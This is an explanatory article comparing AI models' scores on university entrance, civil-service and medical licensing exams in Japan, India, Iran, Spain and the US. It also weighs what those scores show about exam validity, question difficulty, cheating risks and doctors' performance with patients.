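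All three models scored above 80% on both the science and the humanities papers, while the lowest-scoring successful applicant usually gets about 60% of the combined total. Claude came first with just under 90%, followed by Gemini and GPT-5.2. Nagase used newer versions of Claude and Gemini than LifePrompt did (Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), which may explain the different order. Differences in marking may also explain some of it. GPT-5.2 must have earned at least 89% of the written marks in LifePrompt's test, even if it had full marks on the Common Test, while Nagase gave the same model between 80% and Claude's score. All of these models would get in on the results of either test, but it remains unclear which is best.

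Nagase's staff also noticed weaknesses that the total scores don't show. All three models got full marks on the humanities mathematics paper, but they struggled on questions that required information from a diagram. When a question asked for a region to be drawn on a plane, Claude worked out the formulas but couldn't draw it. In Japanese history, candidates have to restate the content of a historical source in the terms historians use, but the models tended only to summarise the source.

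### The Common Test from 2024 to 2026

LifePrompt has also given ChatGPT the nationwide Common Test each January. On the subjects that applicants to Humanities I usually take, the latest version of ChatGPT at the time scored 66% in 2024, 91% in 2025 and 97% in 2026, according to bne IntelliNews' *ChatGPT breezes through Japan's university entrance exams* (2026). In 2026 LifePrompt blocked the model's access to search engines and other websites. The model got full marks in nine of 15 subjects, and its lowest score was 90% in Japanese.

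Human candidates scored much lower on the test. Their average for Japanese, mathematics and English combined was 346.76 out of 600, or 58%, according to interim figures from the educational publisher 旺文社 (*2026年 共通テスト平均点［中間集計］*, 2026). They averaged 59.76 out of 100 in informatics, one of the subjects in which ChatGPT got everything right.

The national average includes many people who would never apply to the University of Tokyo, so it is a weak benchmark for claims about elite admissions. Kawaijuku estimated that an applicant to Humanities I needed 89% in 2026 for an even chance of a place. ChatGPT scored 97%, well above that threshold. Google's model averaged 91.4 across the 15 subjects, close to the level of a borderline applicant, according to GMT8 Press' *Participating in the Japanese college entrance exam and achieving good results* (2026).

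Results on South Korea's university entrance exam are now similar. *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (Jung, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 answered all 74 English reading and mathematics questions correctly in a newspaper reporter's test in November 2026, though the free version of ChatGPT missed 14 of the 46 mathematics questions.

### Whether the 2025 model would have passed

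Reports disagree about whether an OpenAI model passed Tokyo's exam in 2025. Kyodo News reports that GPT-4 failed in 2024 and that o1 passed in 2025. A Yomiuri Shimbun story carried by Asia News Network quotes a LifePrompt official as saying that ChatGPT had not come within range of a pass "last year". The official also said that it had taken only two years to reach the top score. Two years before the 2026 exam was 2024, when all accounts agree that the model failed, so "last year" looks like a slip.

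o1 could have passed despite its mark of 38 in mathematics, so that mark alone does not support the official's claim. The University of Tokyo's table of marks, *令和７(2025)年度 一般選抜（前期日程）第１段階選抜合格者成績及び第２次学力試験合格者成績* (2025), gives the lowest successful total as 321.00 in Science I and 368.67 in Science III. If o1 scored about 91% on the Common Test subjects for science, as it did on those for Humanities I, it would have earned 100 of the 110 points, and the mathematics mark would bring its total to 138. It would then have needed 57% of the 320 points on the other written papers to get into Science I and 72% to get into Science III.

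A later talk by LifePrompt's head, Satoshi Endo, is also consistent with a pass. In October 2025 he told a Tokyo education meeting that anyone could soon cheaply hire a brain of University of Tokyo standard (slides published as 遠藤 (2025), *AI時代の組織の形と身につけていくべき能力*). The 2025 model very probably passed in at least some streams, though the arithmetic leaves more doubt about Science III.

### India's engineering exam

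The Indian Institutes of Technology, the country's elite engineering schools, select students through the JEE Advanced exam. It has two three-hour papers in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and candidates can lose marks for wrong answers. In 2025 ByteDance tested several models on that year's papers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 336.2 out of 360, and the top human candidate scored 332, according to Outlook Business' *Google's Gemini is IIT JEE Topper, Chinese AI Model Gets 4th Rank*.

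Gemini's 336.2 must be an average, because candidates can't score a fraction of a mark on this exam. ByteDance's report mentions five sampled tests, and the published scores of Gemini, Claude Opus 4 (314.4) and OpenAI's o4-mini-high (308.4) all become whole numbers when multiplied by five. An average of five attempts is fairer than the best of five. But Gemini beat the best person by only 4.2 marks, about the value of one question, and some of its five attempts may well have scored lower than that person. ByteDance's figures are good evidence that Gemini was among the top handful of candidates, though weak evidence that it was first.

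Outlook Business also writes that Gemini outperformed more than a million people. Most of them did not take JEE Advanced, which is open only to the 250,000 best candidates from an earlier exam, JEE Main. Those candidates are harder to beat than the larger group, so the result is more impressive than the figure of a million suggests.

In the same comparison, ByteDance reported that its own model, Seed1.6-Thinking, would have placed in India's top ten. The company had no reason to exaggerate a Google model's score, but it chose the test and the conditions, and the questions were already public.

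### India's civil-service exam

The evidence that AI topped India's civil-service exam is much weaker. The Union Public Service Commission (UPSC) selects senior civil servants in three stages. The Preliminary stage has two multiple-choice papers, one in general studies and one in aptitude that candidates only need to pass. On 16 June 2024, the makers of PadhAI, an exam-preparation app, had it answer the general studies paper in a New Delhi hotel in front of journalists and people from the coaching industry. PadhAI attempted 94 of the 100 questions in seven minutes and scored between 170 and 185 out of 200, according to the Indian news site ThePrint. One human candidate who took the same exam expected to score 101 and thought that would be enough to pass.

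The score is a range because the official answers weren't out yet, and the company used keys from several coaching institutes. A right answer earns two marks and a wrong one loses two-thirds of a mark, so changing one answer from right to wrong lowers the score by 2.67 marks. The 15-mark range therefore means the institutes' keys differed on the equivalent of five or six of PadhAI's answers.

PadhAI's chief executive said at the time that this was the highest score in ten years of the exam. The company has since retreated from the wider claim. In *PadhAI, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude Compared for UPSC*, published on PadhAI's own website and updated in August 2026, Mishra says that the result covered one objective paper, that there is no official national ranking of Preliminary candidates to support "higher than any human", and that the press stories all repeat a single company release. Mishra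 adds that nobody has marked a preserved answer sheet against the official key. Companies rarely play down results that promote their products, so this account is more believable than the original one.

The Preliminary marks only decide who goes on to the next stage. The final rank depends only on the Mains and the Personality Test. In the Mains, candidates write essays and long answers by hand on general studies and a subject of their choice. They have to select from what they know, organise it under time pressure and argue for a position. In the Personality Test, a board interviews candidates to decide whether they suit public service, judging qualities such as mental alertness, balance of judgement and integrity.

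PadhAI's demonstration did not test the Mains or the interview. Coaching teachers told ThePrint in 2024 that AI could supply information but couldn't apply it or put it into words as people do. Gemini's history essays have since earned 80% in the Tokyo results, which weakens that objection, but no one has yet shown a model's marks from real Mains examiners. The interview judges a person's character and suitability for office, so it is hard to say what a chatbot's mark would mean.

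### Where models separate on Iran's doctoral exams

Applicants for doctoral study in Iran sit a national multiple-choice exam. Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams*, gave four models the 2024 and 2025 exams in electrical and computer engineering. They dropped 7 ambiguous questions out of 440 and asked the other 433 in both Persian and English. The models also had to read a figure, such as a circuit diagram or a waveform, for 171 of the questions.

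| Model | All questions | Text only | With a figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 79.9% | 84.4% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 82.8% | 71.6% |
| Grok 4 | 71.7% | 82.1% | 55.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.3% | 82.8% | 53.5% |

The four models score almost the same on text-only questions, and nearly the whole gap between the top two and the bottom two comes from questions with figures. The effect of figures could easily be mistaken for a gap in subject knowledge. Grok and Claude did worse in electrical engineering than in computer engineering, but 61% of the electrical questions had a figure, compared with 23% of the computing ones, and the difference between the subjects disappeared once the researchers allowed for that.

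All four models answered 209 of the 433 questions correctly in both languages, and no model answered any of another 28 correctly in either language. These questions don't help rank the models, so the ranking depends on the other 196. Even with this many questions, the 1.5-point gap between GPT-5 and Gemini could easily be chance. Gemini's lead over the best human on JEE Advanced was smaller still, at 1.2% of the marks on a single year's exam.

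The language of the questions changed total scores by at most 2.5 points, but each model answered between 14% and 20% of questions correctly in one language and incorrectly in the other. The researchers used the models through Perplexity, a search product, without switching off web search, so they treat the scores as upper limits on what the models could do from memory. They had no data on human candidates and make no claim about how the models would rank among them.

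### Ranking people when a machine comes first

AI models don't compete for places, so their scores don't change how applicants rank. The top human candidate in Science III in 2026 scored 453 of 550 points, or 82%, which leaves room to separate strong candidates. GPT-5.2's score of 503 doesn't make the exam too easy for people.

If examiners tried to write papers that AI models fail, a later or different model might still do well on them. ChatGPT got less than a third of the marks in mathematics a year before its perfect score, and Gemini had little difficulty with the world history paper on which GPT-5.2 did badly. Questions chosen because models get them wrong may also not be the best ones for identifying promising students.

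The ranking does become unreliable if some candidates secretly use a model, and honest candidates can lose places as a result. Every cheat admitted to Science III takes one of its 97 places from someone else, whereas a cheat who passes a licensing exam doesn't cause anyone else to fail. It wouldn't take much help to change who gets in, since in 2025 the average successful candidate scored 27 points above the lowest successful one, less than a quarter of the marks for the mathematics paper. Accountancy bodies already have to deal with AI cheating in exams where candidates don't compete for places.

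Japanese commentators disagree about whether universities should still select for these abilities. Satoshi Kurihara, who heads the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, told Kyodo News that a high AI score is as natural as a calculator's speed at arithmetic, and that it is time to rethink exams that test memory and calculation. Endo, whose company ran the test, argues in the 2025 slides that people need Japanese and mathematics more than ever, to explain their thinking to an AI and to avoid accepting its replies uncritically. Deciding between these views would require evidence on whether people with high exam scores go on to do better work with AI than people with low scores, which a model's own score cannot provide.

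The University of Tokyo is opening its first new faculty in about 70 years and will choose the students without a written exam. *【東大入試で"動画提出"必須？】* (西岡, 2026) reports that applicants submit a video in English and a record of their activities. The faculty wants people who can identify a social problem and work on it with others, which a written exam measures badly. But applicants make the video at home, where a chatbot can write the script, so the university will find it harder to know how much of the work is theirs.

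## Spain's 2026 exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy

The results from Tokyo and India are mostly total scores. For Spain's health exams, researchers also know what share of candidates got each question right, so they can check whether models and people tend to miss the same questions.

### What the exams decide

Doctors in Spain can practise with a medical degree, but they need a training post to specialise in a field such as surgery or dermatology. The 46 specialties each take four or five years of training, according to *GPT-4o and OpenAI o1 Performance*, a study of older models. Doctors compete for the posts through a national exam called the MIR (Médico Interno Residente, or resident doctor). Nurses sit the EIR, psychologists the PIR and pharmacists the FIR.

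*Orden SND/928/2025, de 14 de agosto* (Ministerio de Sanidad, 2025), the health ministry's order for the January 2026 exams, sets the same format for all four selection exams. Each has 200 questions with four options, plus 10 reserve questions to replace any that the examiners annul. Candidates have four and a half hours. A right answer earns three marks, a wrong one loses one and a blank scores nothing, so blind guessing gains nothing on average. The ministry rescales the marks so that the average for the top tenth of candidates equals 90 points, then adds about 10 points for university grades, which it scales in a similar way. Any exam mark above zero is enough to enter the ranking.

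A few marks can decide which specialty a doctor practises for life. Vaquero Reina (2026) reported in *Dermatología vuelve a reinar en el MIR 2026* that more than 16,000 people were competing for 9,278 posts. The 350 best-placed doctors chose theirs on the first day, in May 2026, and dermatology posts ran out in record time.

One MIR question in the Ministerio de Sanidad's *Formulario preguntas de examen del año 2025-26* includes an X-ray of a 17-year-old who has had knee pain for three months after a minor injury. Candidates must choose which condition belongs among the possible diagnoses. The official answer is osteosarcoma, a bone cancer. The wrong options are a bone infection, a joint disorder and a different tumour.

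### Four models and 839 questions

*Evaluating the Efficacy of ChatGPT* reports that GPT-4 scored 86.8% on the text questions of the 2022 MIR, but only 13% on the questions with images when it read them in Spanish. Four years later, models had almost no room left to improve on the MIR. In *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026) gave all four January 2026 exams to GPT-5.2, at three levels of reasoning effort, and to Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. They tested each of these six versions with a neutral prompt and with an instruction to answer as an expert, and ran each of the 12 set-ups once on 839 valid questions.

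| | MIR | EIR | PIR | FIR | All four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2, high effort | 99.5% | 90.5% | 92.4% | 97.1% | 94.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97.5% | 90.0% | 90.5% | 96.1% | 93.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.0% | 85.9% | 88.6% | 94.7% | 91.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.2% | 85.5% | 82.4% | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| Exam-academy teachers | 97.0% | 93.2% | 88.1% | 93.7% | not given |
| Candidates, on questions they attempted | 67.7% | 61.7% | 55.2% | 65.6% | 62.5% |

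The table gives the models' scores for the neutral prompt. The expert instruction changed a model's score by less than one point. Eight of the 12 set-ups scored between 93.4% and 94.8%, and with one run each the study can't show which of them is best.

The nursing scores are probably too low. Each exam has 210 questions, including reserves, but the study counts 220 valid ones for the nursing exam (EIR). Ten of these have no candidate data and refer to images that the models didn't receive. GPT-5.2 got at most one of the ten right, so these records may be faulty. Excluding them and one psychology question raises its overall score to 95.9%.

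Some of the same researchers had already published the MIR results separately. *Frontier Large Language Models on the 2026 Spanish MIR Examination* (Carpio Salmerón, Carazo-Casas and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 answered 199 of the 200 questions correctly. That earns 596 out of 600 under the official marking, where the only higher scores possible are 597 and 600. The researchers ran the models two days after the ministry released the exam. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 the year before, so the model can't have been trained on the exam, though its training data may well have included similar questions from earlier years.

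Both studies received funding from Healthcademia, whose exam chatbot the researchers also tested. García-Hidalgo and colleagues excluded the chatbot from the main analysis and reported that it scored 80.4%, lower than any of the 12 set-ups, so the results do not favour the funder.

### Whether people and models find the same questions hard

A question's item facility is the share of test-takers who answer it correctly. García-Hidalgo and colleagues calculated it separately for the candidates who attempted each question and for the 12 set-ups. They then used a rank correlation to measure how well the two orders of difficulty agree. The correlation is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

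Here is an invented exam with five questions.

| Question | People right | Rank | Set-ups right | Rank | Difference in rank, squared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90% | 1 | 11 of 12 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 75% | 2 | 10 of 12 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 60% | 3 | 9 of 12 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 35% | 4 | 12 of 12 | 1 | 9 |
| E | 20% | 5 | 6 of 12 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 12. For *n* questions without ties, the correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) ÷ (*n* × (*n*² − 1)). Here that is 1 − 72 ÷ 120, or 0.40. E is the hardest question for both people and models, and A, B and C are in the same order for both. But most people miss D, which every set-up gets right.

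The correlation was also 0.40 on the real exams (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.45), based on the 828 questions with complete data for people and models. It was lowest for the MIR (0.30) and highest for psychology (0.49).

A low correlation could simply mean that the models score too high. All 12 set-ups correctly answered the same 668 of the 828 questions (80.7%), so those questions tie as the easiest in the models' ranking, and with so many ties it can't match the human ranking closely. To test this explanation, the researchers simulated what the correlation would be if the models were just stronger candidates.

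In the simulation, each question has a single difficulty, the same for people and models, and the models have the same advantage on every question. The standard formula multiplies the odds that a person gets the question right by a fixed number to get the models' odds. With an invented multiplier of 20, models get a question right 99% of the time if 90% of people do, 95% of the time if 50% of people do, and 83% of the time if 20% of people do. The order of difficulty is the same for models as for people.

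García-Hidalgo and colleagues set the advantage so that the simulation matched the models' actual average, then ran it 2,000 times. The expected correlation was 0.63, and no run gave a figure as low as 0.40. The simulation also predicted about 51 questions that all 12 set-ups but fewer than half of the candidates would get right, while the actual number was 147. No question was clearly easy for people and hard for models, as the simulation predicted.

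The high scores therefore explain only part of the mismatch. A doctor who scored 95% probably missed questions that most doctors miss, but it is much less safe to assume this about a model.

The gap between 0.40 and 0.63 may still exaggerate the difference. The 12 set-ups use only four models, three of them from the same company. A single doctor's mistakes wouldn't follow the national averages exactly either, and averaging over four models smooths out individual quirks much less than averaging over thousands of candidates. The researchers say only that the result rules out the particular model they simulated. The result also comes from one year's exams, and the confidence intervals don't account for how much a model's answers would change on a second run.

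### Wrong options, long answers and missing pictures

On 147 questions, candidates chose one particular wrong answer more often than the right one. (This is a different group from the 147 above, though 77 questions are in both.) Candidates got these questions right 24.4% of the time on average, and the models 79.5%. The models averaged 96.2% on the other questions.

When the models answered wrongly, they usually chose the wrong option most popular with candidates. They did so in 63.7% of the set-ups' 672 wrong answers, whereas choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. But some wrong options are more plausible than others, so the researchers also calculated the rate expected if models picked wrong options in the same proportions as candidates who got the question wrong. That rate was 64.9%, and the difference is well within chance. The researchers devised this comparison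 after seeing the data, and they don't take the match as proof that models share people's misconceptions.

Models might also have scored well by exploiting clues in how examiners write questions. The researchers trained a simple program on 11 surface features, such as the length and position of each option and words like "always". Without any medical knowledge, it chose the right answer 34.4% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Nearly all of this gain came from examiners' tendency to make the right answer the longest. Always picking the longest option gave 34.6%. Under the official marking, a candidate who always did this would get about 77 marks out of 600, enough to enter the ranking but not to compete for a post.

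There is no clear sign that the models relied on such clues. They did slightly better on the questions that the program could solve, but so did people, and the models' advantage disappeared after allowing for that. This test can't detect whether a model had seen similar questions in training, and the researchers have not yet tried the exams with reworded questions.

The researchers supplied the MIR's 24 images by hand, and the models scored 89.9% on the questions with images and 96.6% on the rest. For the nursing and pharmacy exams, they sent only the text, and the models scored 71.2% on the questions with images and 95.1% on the rest. The exams have different questions, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the images.

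Carpio Salmerón and colleagues gave models the same MIR questions with and without the images. Scores generally fell without the images, especially for smaller models, but often stayed high. The academy teachers got all 24 right without them. Many of these questions evidently don't depend on the picture. In one EIR question from the Ministerio de Sanidad, candidates look at an image and choose which item a nurse does *not* need for giving medication. One option is a Gripper needle, which nurses use with ports implanted under the skin, so anyone who knows the needle can guess what the picture shows.

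### Whether a machine's pass makes an exam invalid

Scores like these invite the conclusion that the exams no longer work. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. An exam is valid only if nobody can pass it without the ability it is meant to measure.
2. GPT-5.2 can pass the MIR.
3. GPT-5.2 doesn't have the ability that the MIR is meant to measure.

If these premises hold, the MIR is not valid. The second is plainly true. The third is disputable because the model clearly has a great deal of medical knowledge, and nobody in these studies tested what it can do with patients.

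The argument fails at its first premise. Validity concerns what a score shows about the people who take the exam. A phone camera can read the bottom line of an optician's chart, but the chart still measures eyesight, because people can only read the letters by seeing them. Similarly, a candidate without a phone has to know medicine to get through 200 medical questions. People's scores still vary with what they know. On the MIR, the average candidate got about two-thirds of the questions right and the teachers 97%, although the teachers' familiarity with the exam must account for some of the difference.

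García-Hidalgo and colleagues also write that their findings do not "invalidate the examinations for human candidates", and point out that a question that is easy for a model can still be hard for people. They didn't measure how well each question separates strong candidates from weak ones, so their study isn't evidence that the exams are good either. Model scores also provide no evidence about whether doctors with higher exam scores treat patients better.

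Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026) note in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* that it is far less clear what conclusions AI models' exam scores support.

Two concerns remain, and one is cheating. The reply holds only if candidates answer from their own knowledge, and a candidate with a hidden link to GPT-5.2 doesn't. A right answer earns three marks and a wrong one loses one, so turning ten wrong answers into right ones adds 40 marks out of 600. The ministry has responded by tightening security while keeping the exam's format the same. For 2026 it banned the use of phones and smart glasses in the exam room and told candidates to keep such devices switched off. For January 2027, according to BOE (2026), Spain's official gazette, candidates may not even carry them, and the only watch allowed is a plain one with hands. Staff may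 use passive detectors that pick up radio signals or magnetic materials, but telecoms law forbids them to jam signals. A detected signal is only grounds for further checks.

Another question is whether the profession still needs people to have the ability the exam tests. In *El problema del examen MIR es lo que mide*, a letter to the public health journal *Gaceta Sanitaria*, García-Iglesias, Ventura García and colleagues (2026) argue that the public debate about fraud and AI misses the deeper problem, which is that the MIR tests short-term memory and endurance and ignores communication, professional values and the social causes of illness. They add that medical schools teach to the exam because it decides so much. Spain and Italy are the only European Union countries that base nearly all of the selection on one exam, while France and Estonia add an interview or an OSCE (objective structured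 clinical examination), in which candidates treat actors playing patients at a series of stations.

This criticism does not depend on AI having passed the MIR, though AI adds to it, because knowledge that a doctor can look up in seconds may be worth less in a selection exam. But the letter presents no data on how doctors selected in other ways perform, and its authors, several of whom are anthropologists, have a stake in its call for a larger role for the social sciences and humanities.

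Weak evidence also suggests that the MIR isn't purely a memory test. García-Hidalgo and colleagues had another AI model classify GPT-5.2's explanations of its correct answers. It labelled 62% of the MIR explanations as clinical reasoning and 37% as recall. In the other three exams, recall was more common. No clinician checked the labels, and an explanation written afterwards may not match how the model reached its answer.

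### Predicting how hard a new question will be

Examiners usually find out how hard a new question is by pretesting it, which means having candidates answer it before it counts. Pretesting is slow and expensive, and anyone who sees a question might leak it. If models could predict difficulty from a question's text, examiners would need less pretesting.

The Decoder's *The "curse of knowledge" means smarter AI models don't understand* describes a test in which more than 20 models, including GPT-5, could answer questions many students miss but had little sense of what makes them hard for people. The Spanish results point to the same problem, since a question that all 12 set-ups answer correctly may be easy or very hard for candidates.

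Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, got better predictions by showing open-weight models two questions at a time, with the answers, and asking which would be harder for candidates. They paired each question with at least 40 others and showed each pair in both orders, because a model may favour whichever question comes first. They used 667 retired questions from the USMLE, the US medical licensing exam, and 528 from the PANCE, which certifies physician assistants. Two of the three researchers work for the body that runs the PANCE.

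The Bradley–Terry model, a standard method, turned these verdicts into one difficulty score per question. Under the model, the probability that question *i* is judged harder than question *j* is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*s*ⱼ − *s*ᵢ)), where *s* is a question's score. Two questions with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being judged harder, and a question one point above another has a 73% chance. Most of the benefit came from the first 10 to 15 comparisons per question.

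The researchers also had 13 models answer the questions and recorded the probability each model gave to the right option. The largest models were not always the most useful for estimating difficulty. A model that gets almost everything right gives little information about which questions are hard, and a weak model may fail on questions that people find easy.

Combining these signals with simple features, such as question length, gave rank correlations with actual difficulty of up to .447 on the USMLE questions and .494 on the PANCE questions. The simple features alone gave .228 and .100. The best system in a 2024 competition on the same USMLE questions reached .25. Most of the improvement over the simple features came from the models' comparisons, and the gain from having models answer the questions was small enough that it could be due to chance.

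These correlations are modest. On the USMLE questions, the typical prediction error was only about a tenth smaller than the error from predicting average difficulty for every question. The test sets had only 201 and 158 questions, and some of the models may have seen the USMLE questions, which have been public since 2024, in training. The PANCE difficulty figures were never public, so the similar result there is reassuring. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the predictions are not good enough to replace pretesting.

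Predicting question difficulty with open-weight models is most useful to exam boards with secret questions, because the models can run on a board's own computers. Anthropic's much stronger Claude Opus 5 did about as well when asked to rate each question's difficulty directly (.443 and .488), but a board would have to send its questions to another company to use it. A board that can't pretest its questions could use the open-weight models to pick out those that look unusually easy or hard, and have its experts review them before the exam. A board that can pretest only on a few people could combine their answers with the models' predictions to get a steadier estimate of difficulty.

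## Whether medical exam scores predict performance with patients

Nobody in the Spanish studies followed the candidates into practice, so the scores can't show whether high scorers become good doctors. Researchers in the United States can check this by linking doctors' exam results to hospital records. AI models have no such records, so researchers test them with altered questions, members of the public and simulated patients.

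### Models on the US licensing exam

Doctors in the United States must pass the three exams of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). Students usually take Step 1, which emphasises basic science, after two years of medical school, and Step 2 Clinical Knowledge in their fourth year. Doctors take Step 3 after at least six months of further training. The pass mark varies by year, but candidates need to answer about 60% of the questions correctly.

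Kung, Cheatham and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE*, tested ChatGPT on the exam's published sample questions, excluding those with images, within weeks of the chatbot's release in late 2022. With the multiple-choice questions exactly as printed, it scored 55.8% on Step 1, 59.1% on Step 2 and 61.3% on Step 3. These figures exclude answers that the physicians marking them classed as indeterminate. With those answers included, the scores fall to 36.1%, 56.9% and 55.7%, and ChatGPT fails all three exams. The lower figures are the fairer comparison because a human candidate gets no credit for failing to choose an option.

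ChatGPT came close to passing Steps 2 and 3 of the USMLE, a large advance over earlier models, which had scored between 37% and 50% on similar questions. *How Does ChatGPT Perform on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE)?* reports similar results, with scores from 42% to 64.4% on four sets of Step 1 and Step 2 questions.

*Pure Wisdom or Potemkin Villages?* reports that GPT-4 answered 84.7% of 229 Step 3 practice questions correctly, while the older GPT-3.5 answered 56.9% of 1,840. By spring 2025, OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini had answered 65 of 68 questions (95.6%) correctly, as Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Those questions came from MedQA, a collection of exam-style questions that has been public since 2021. The models may well have seen some of them in training, but that can't fully explain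 the high scores, because GPT-5.2 did even better on Spain's 2026 MIR, which it can't have seen.

### Doctors' scores and their patients

The best-known evidence on doctors comes from a 2024 study by Norcini and colleagues in *Academic Medicine*. It covered 196,881 hospital stays in Pennsylvania between 2017 and 2019 for heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, stroke or chronic lung disease. It included more than 1,750 doctors, all family physicians or general internists, according to the exam programme's announcement, USMLE's *New Study* (2023). For each standard deviation higher a doctor had scored, the odds that a patient would die in hospital were 5.51% lower.

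Patients in the same hospital share its nurses and equipment, so if good hospitals hire high scorers, those doctors could look better than they are. To address this, Abulela, Jurich and colleagues re-analysed the Pennsylvania data in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (2025), using a model that separates differences between doctors from differences between hospitals. They included one stay per patient, covering 150,907 patients, 1,744 doctors and 170 hospitals, and adjusted for the patient's age, illness and other conditions. The result hardly changed. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 6% lower odds of death (odds ratio 0.94, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 0.99).

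In these data 2.66% of patients died in hospital, or about 27.3 for every 1,000 who survived. Multiplying that ratio by 0.94 gives 25.7 deaths per 1,000 survivors, or 2.5% of patients. A doctor who scored one standard deviation higher would therefore lose about 1.6 fewer patients in every 1,000 on average. That adds up to many lives across millions of hospital stays, but no patient could notice the difference between two doctors.

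The score is also a poor guide to how well a particular doctor's patients will do. Differences between doctors accounted for about 5% of the variation in patients' likelihood of dying, and differences between hospitals for 12%. When Abulela and colleagues added exam scores to their model, the estimated variation between doctors stayed the same to two decimal places, so the scores explained very little of why some doctors' patients did better than others'.

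The Sheriff of Sodium's *Journal Club* (2024), a critique of the Norcini study on a medical-education blog, raises harder objections. The researchers have ties to the National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps run the exam, and candidates' fees funded the work. Outsiders cannot repeat the study without access to the scores. The researchers left out hospitalists, who specialise in hospital care, even though the study was about deaths in hospital. They also attributed each patient's outcome to a single doctor, although many people treat a stroke patient.

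That last objection is weaker than it looks, because if the records sometimes name the wrong doctor at random, the error should shrink the association between exam scores and patients' outcomes, not create one. It would create one if high scorers also had better colleagues, which is quite possible because hospitals use exam scores to choose trainees. A doctor with a high score may also get a better training post and learn more there. The score would then still predict patients' outcomes, but partly because it led to better training.

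In *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024) followed 6,898 newly trained hospitalists through 455,120 hospital stays by patients on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme that mainly covers older people. They compared patient deaths with the doctors' scores on the specialist exam that internists take after their training, adjusting for differences between hospitals. Patients of doctors in the top quarter of scores were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter. About 3.5% of all the patients died in that time, so the difference is nearly 3 deaths per 1,000.

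If scores follow a bell curve, the average doctor in the top quarter is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average doctor in the bottom quarter. The association is therefore roughly 3% per standard deviation, about half as large as in Pennsylvania. The exams and the outcomes differ, so the two figures needn't match. After 30 days the gap between the top and bottom quarters had shrunk to 3.5%, and length of stay did not differ by score.

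Gray and colleagues also looked at the ratings that supervisors gave the same doctors at the end of their training. Doctors with high ratings had no better results than those with low ones. One might expect the ratings to predict results better than exam scores, since the supervisors had watched these doctors work for years.

In Britain, *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* links weak results in postgraduate exams to later disciplinary sanctions. These studies are all observational and follow only people who qualified. Abulela and colleagues think that leaving out those who failed makes the exam look less useful than it is, since those candidates might have done worst with patients. The omission also means that examiners can't use the results to decide where to set the cut score.

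The association can't be carried over to a model, which may match these doctors' scores but has none of their training with patients.

### Changing the right answer

Bedi and colleagues tested whether models work through medical questions or recognise familiar patterns in them. They took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the right option in each with "None of the other answers". In one question, the right answer had been "Reassurance", meaning that the patient needed no treatment. A candidate now has to reject all the other options. A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of the questions, and the researchers gave six models both versions of those 68.

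| Model | Original questions | Altered questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o | 85.3% to 92.6% | 48.5% to 61.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% |

The table gives a range for the three models in the middle because the paper's own text and table differ on which model had which score. Every model did worse on the altered questions. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost 9 and 16 points, and the others lost 26 to 38.

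Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasoned would do equally well on both versions, because the medicine is the same. But the altered questions are probably harder for people too. An unsure candidate can pick the most plausible option on the original question, but on the altered one they must be confident that three or more options are wrong. Exam questions also tend to ask for the best of the options offered, so a candidate has some reason to distrust "none". The researchers did not test doctors or students on the altered questions, so nobody knows how much of the drop is specific to models.

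The test shows that a model scoring 90% on the usual format can do much worse on a slightly different one. It is weaker evidence about current models, since the reasoning models of early 2025 already held up much better than the others.

### When members of the public ask the questions

The gap is larger when somebody else has to describe the problem to the model. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) summarises an Oxford-led randomised trial with 1,298 people, chosen to reflect the UK's adult population. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out, or a new mother who is constantly breathless and exhausted. Participants had to decide what the condition might be and what to do about it, such as see a GP or go to hospital.

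The researchers gave some participants a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The others could use any source they chose, according to 404 Media's *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds*, and many would have searched the web.

Working alone, the models identified the right condition in 94.9% of scenarios. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, according to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026). eNCA's *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* reports that only about 45% chose the right course of action. On both measures, chatbot users did no better than the people without a chatbot.

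Bean and colleagues found that participants often didn't know which details the model needed. Small changes in how they worded a question could produce very different answers, and the replies mixed good and bad advice that participants struggled to tell apart. Some participants also misunderstood the advice or ignored it.

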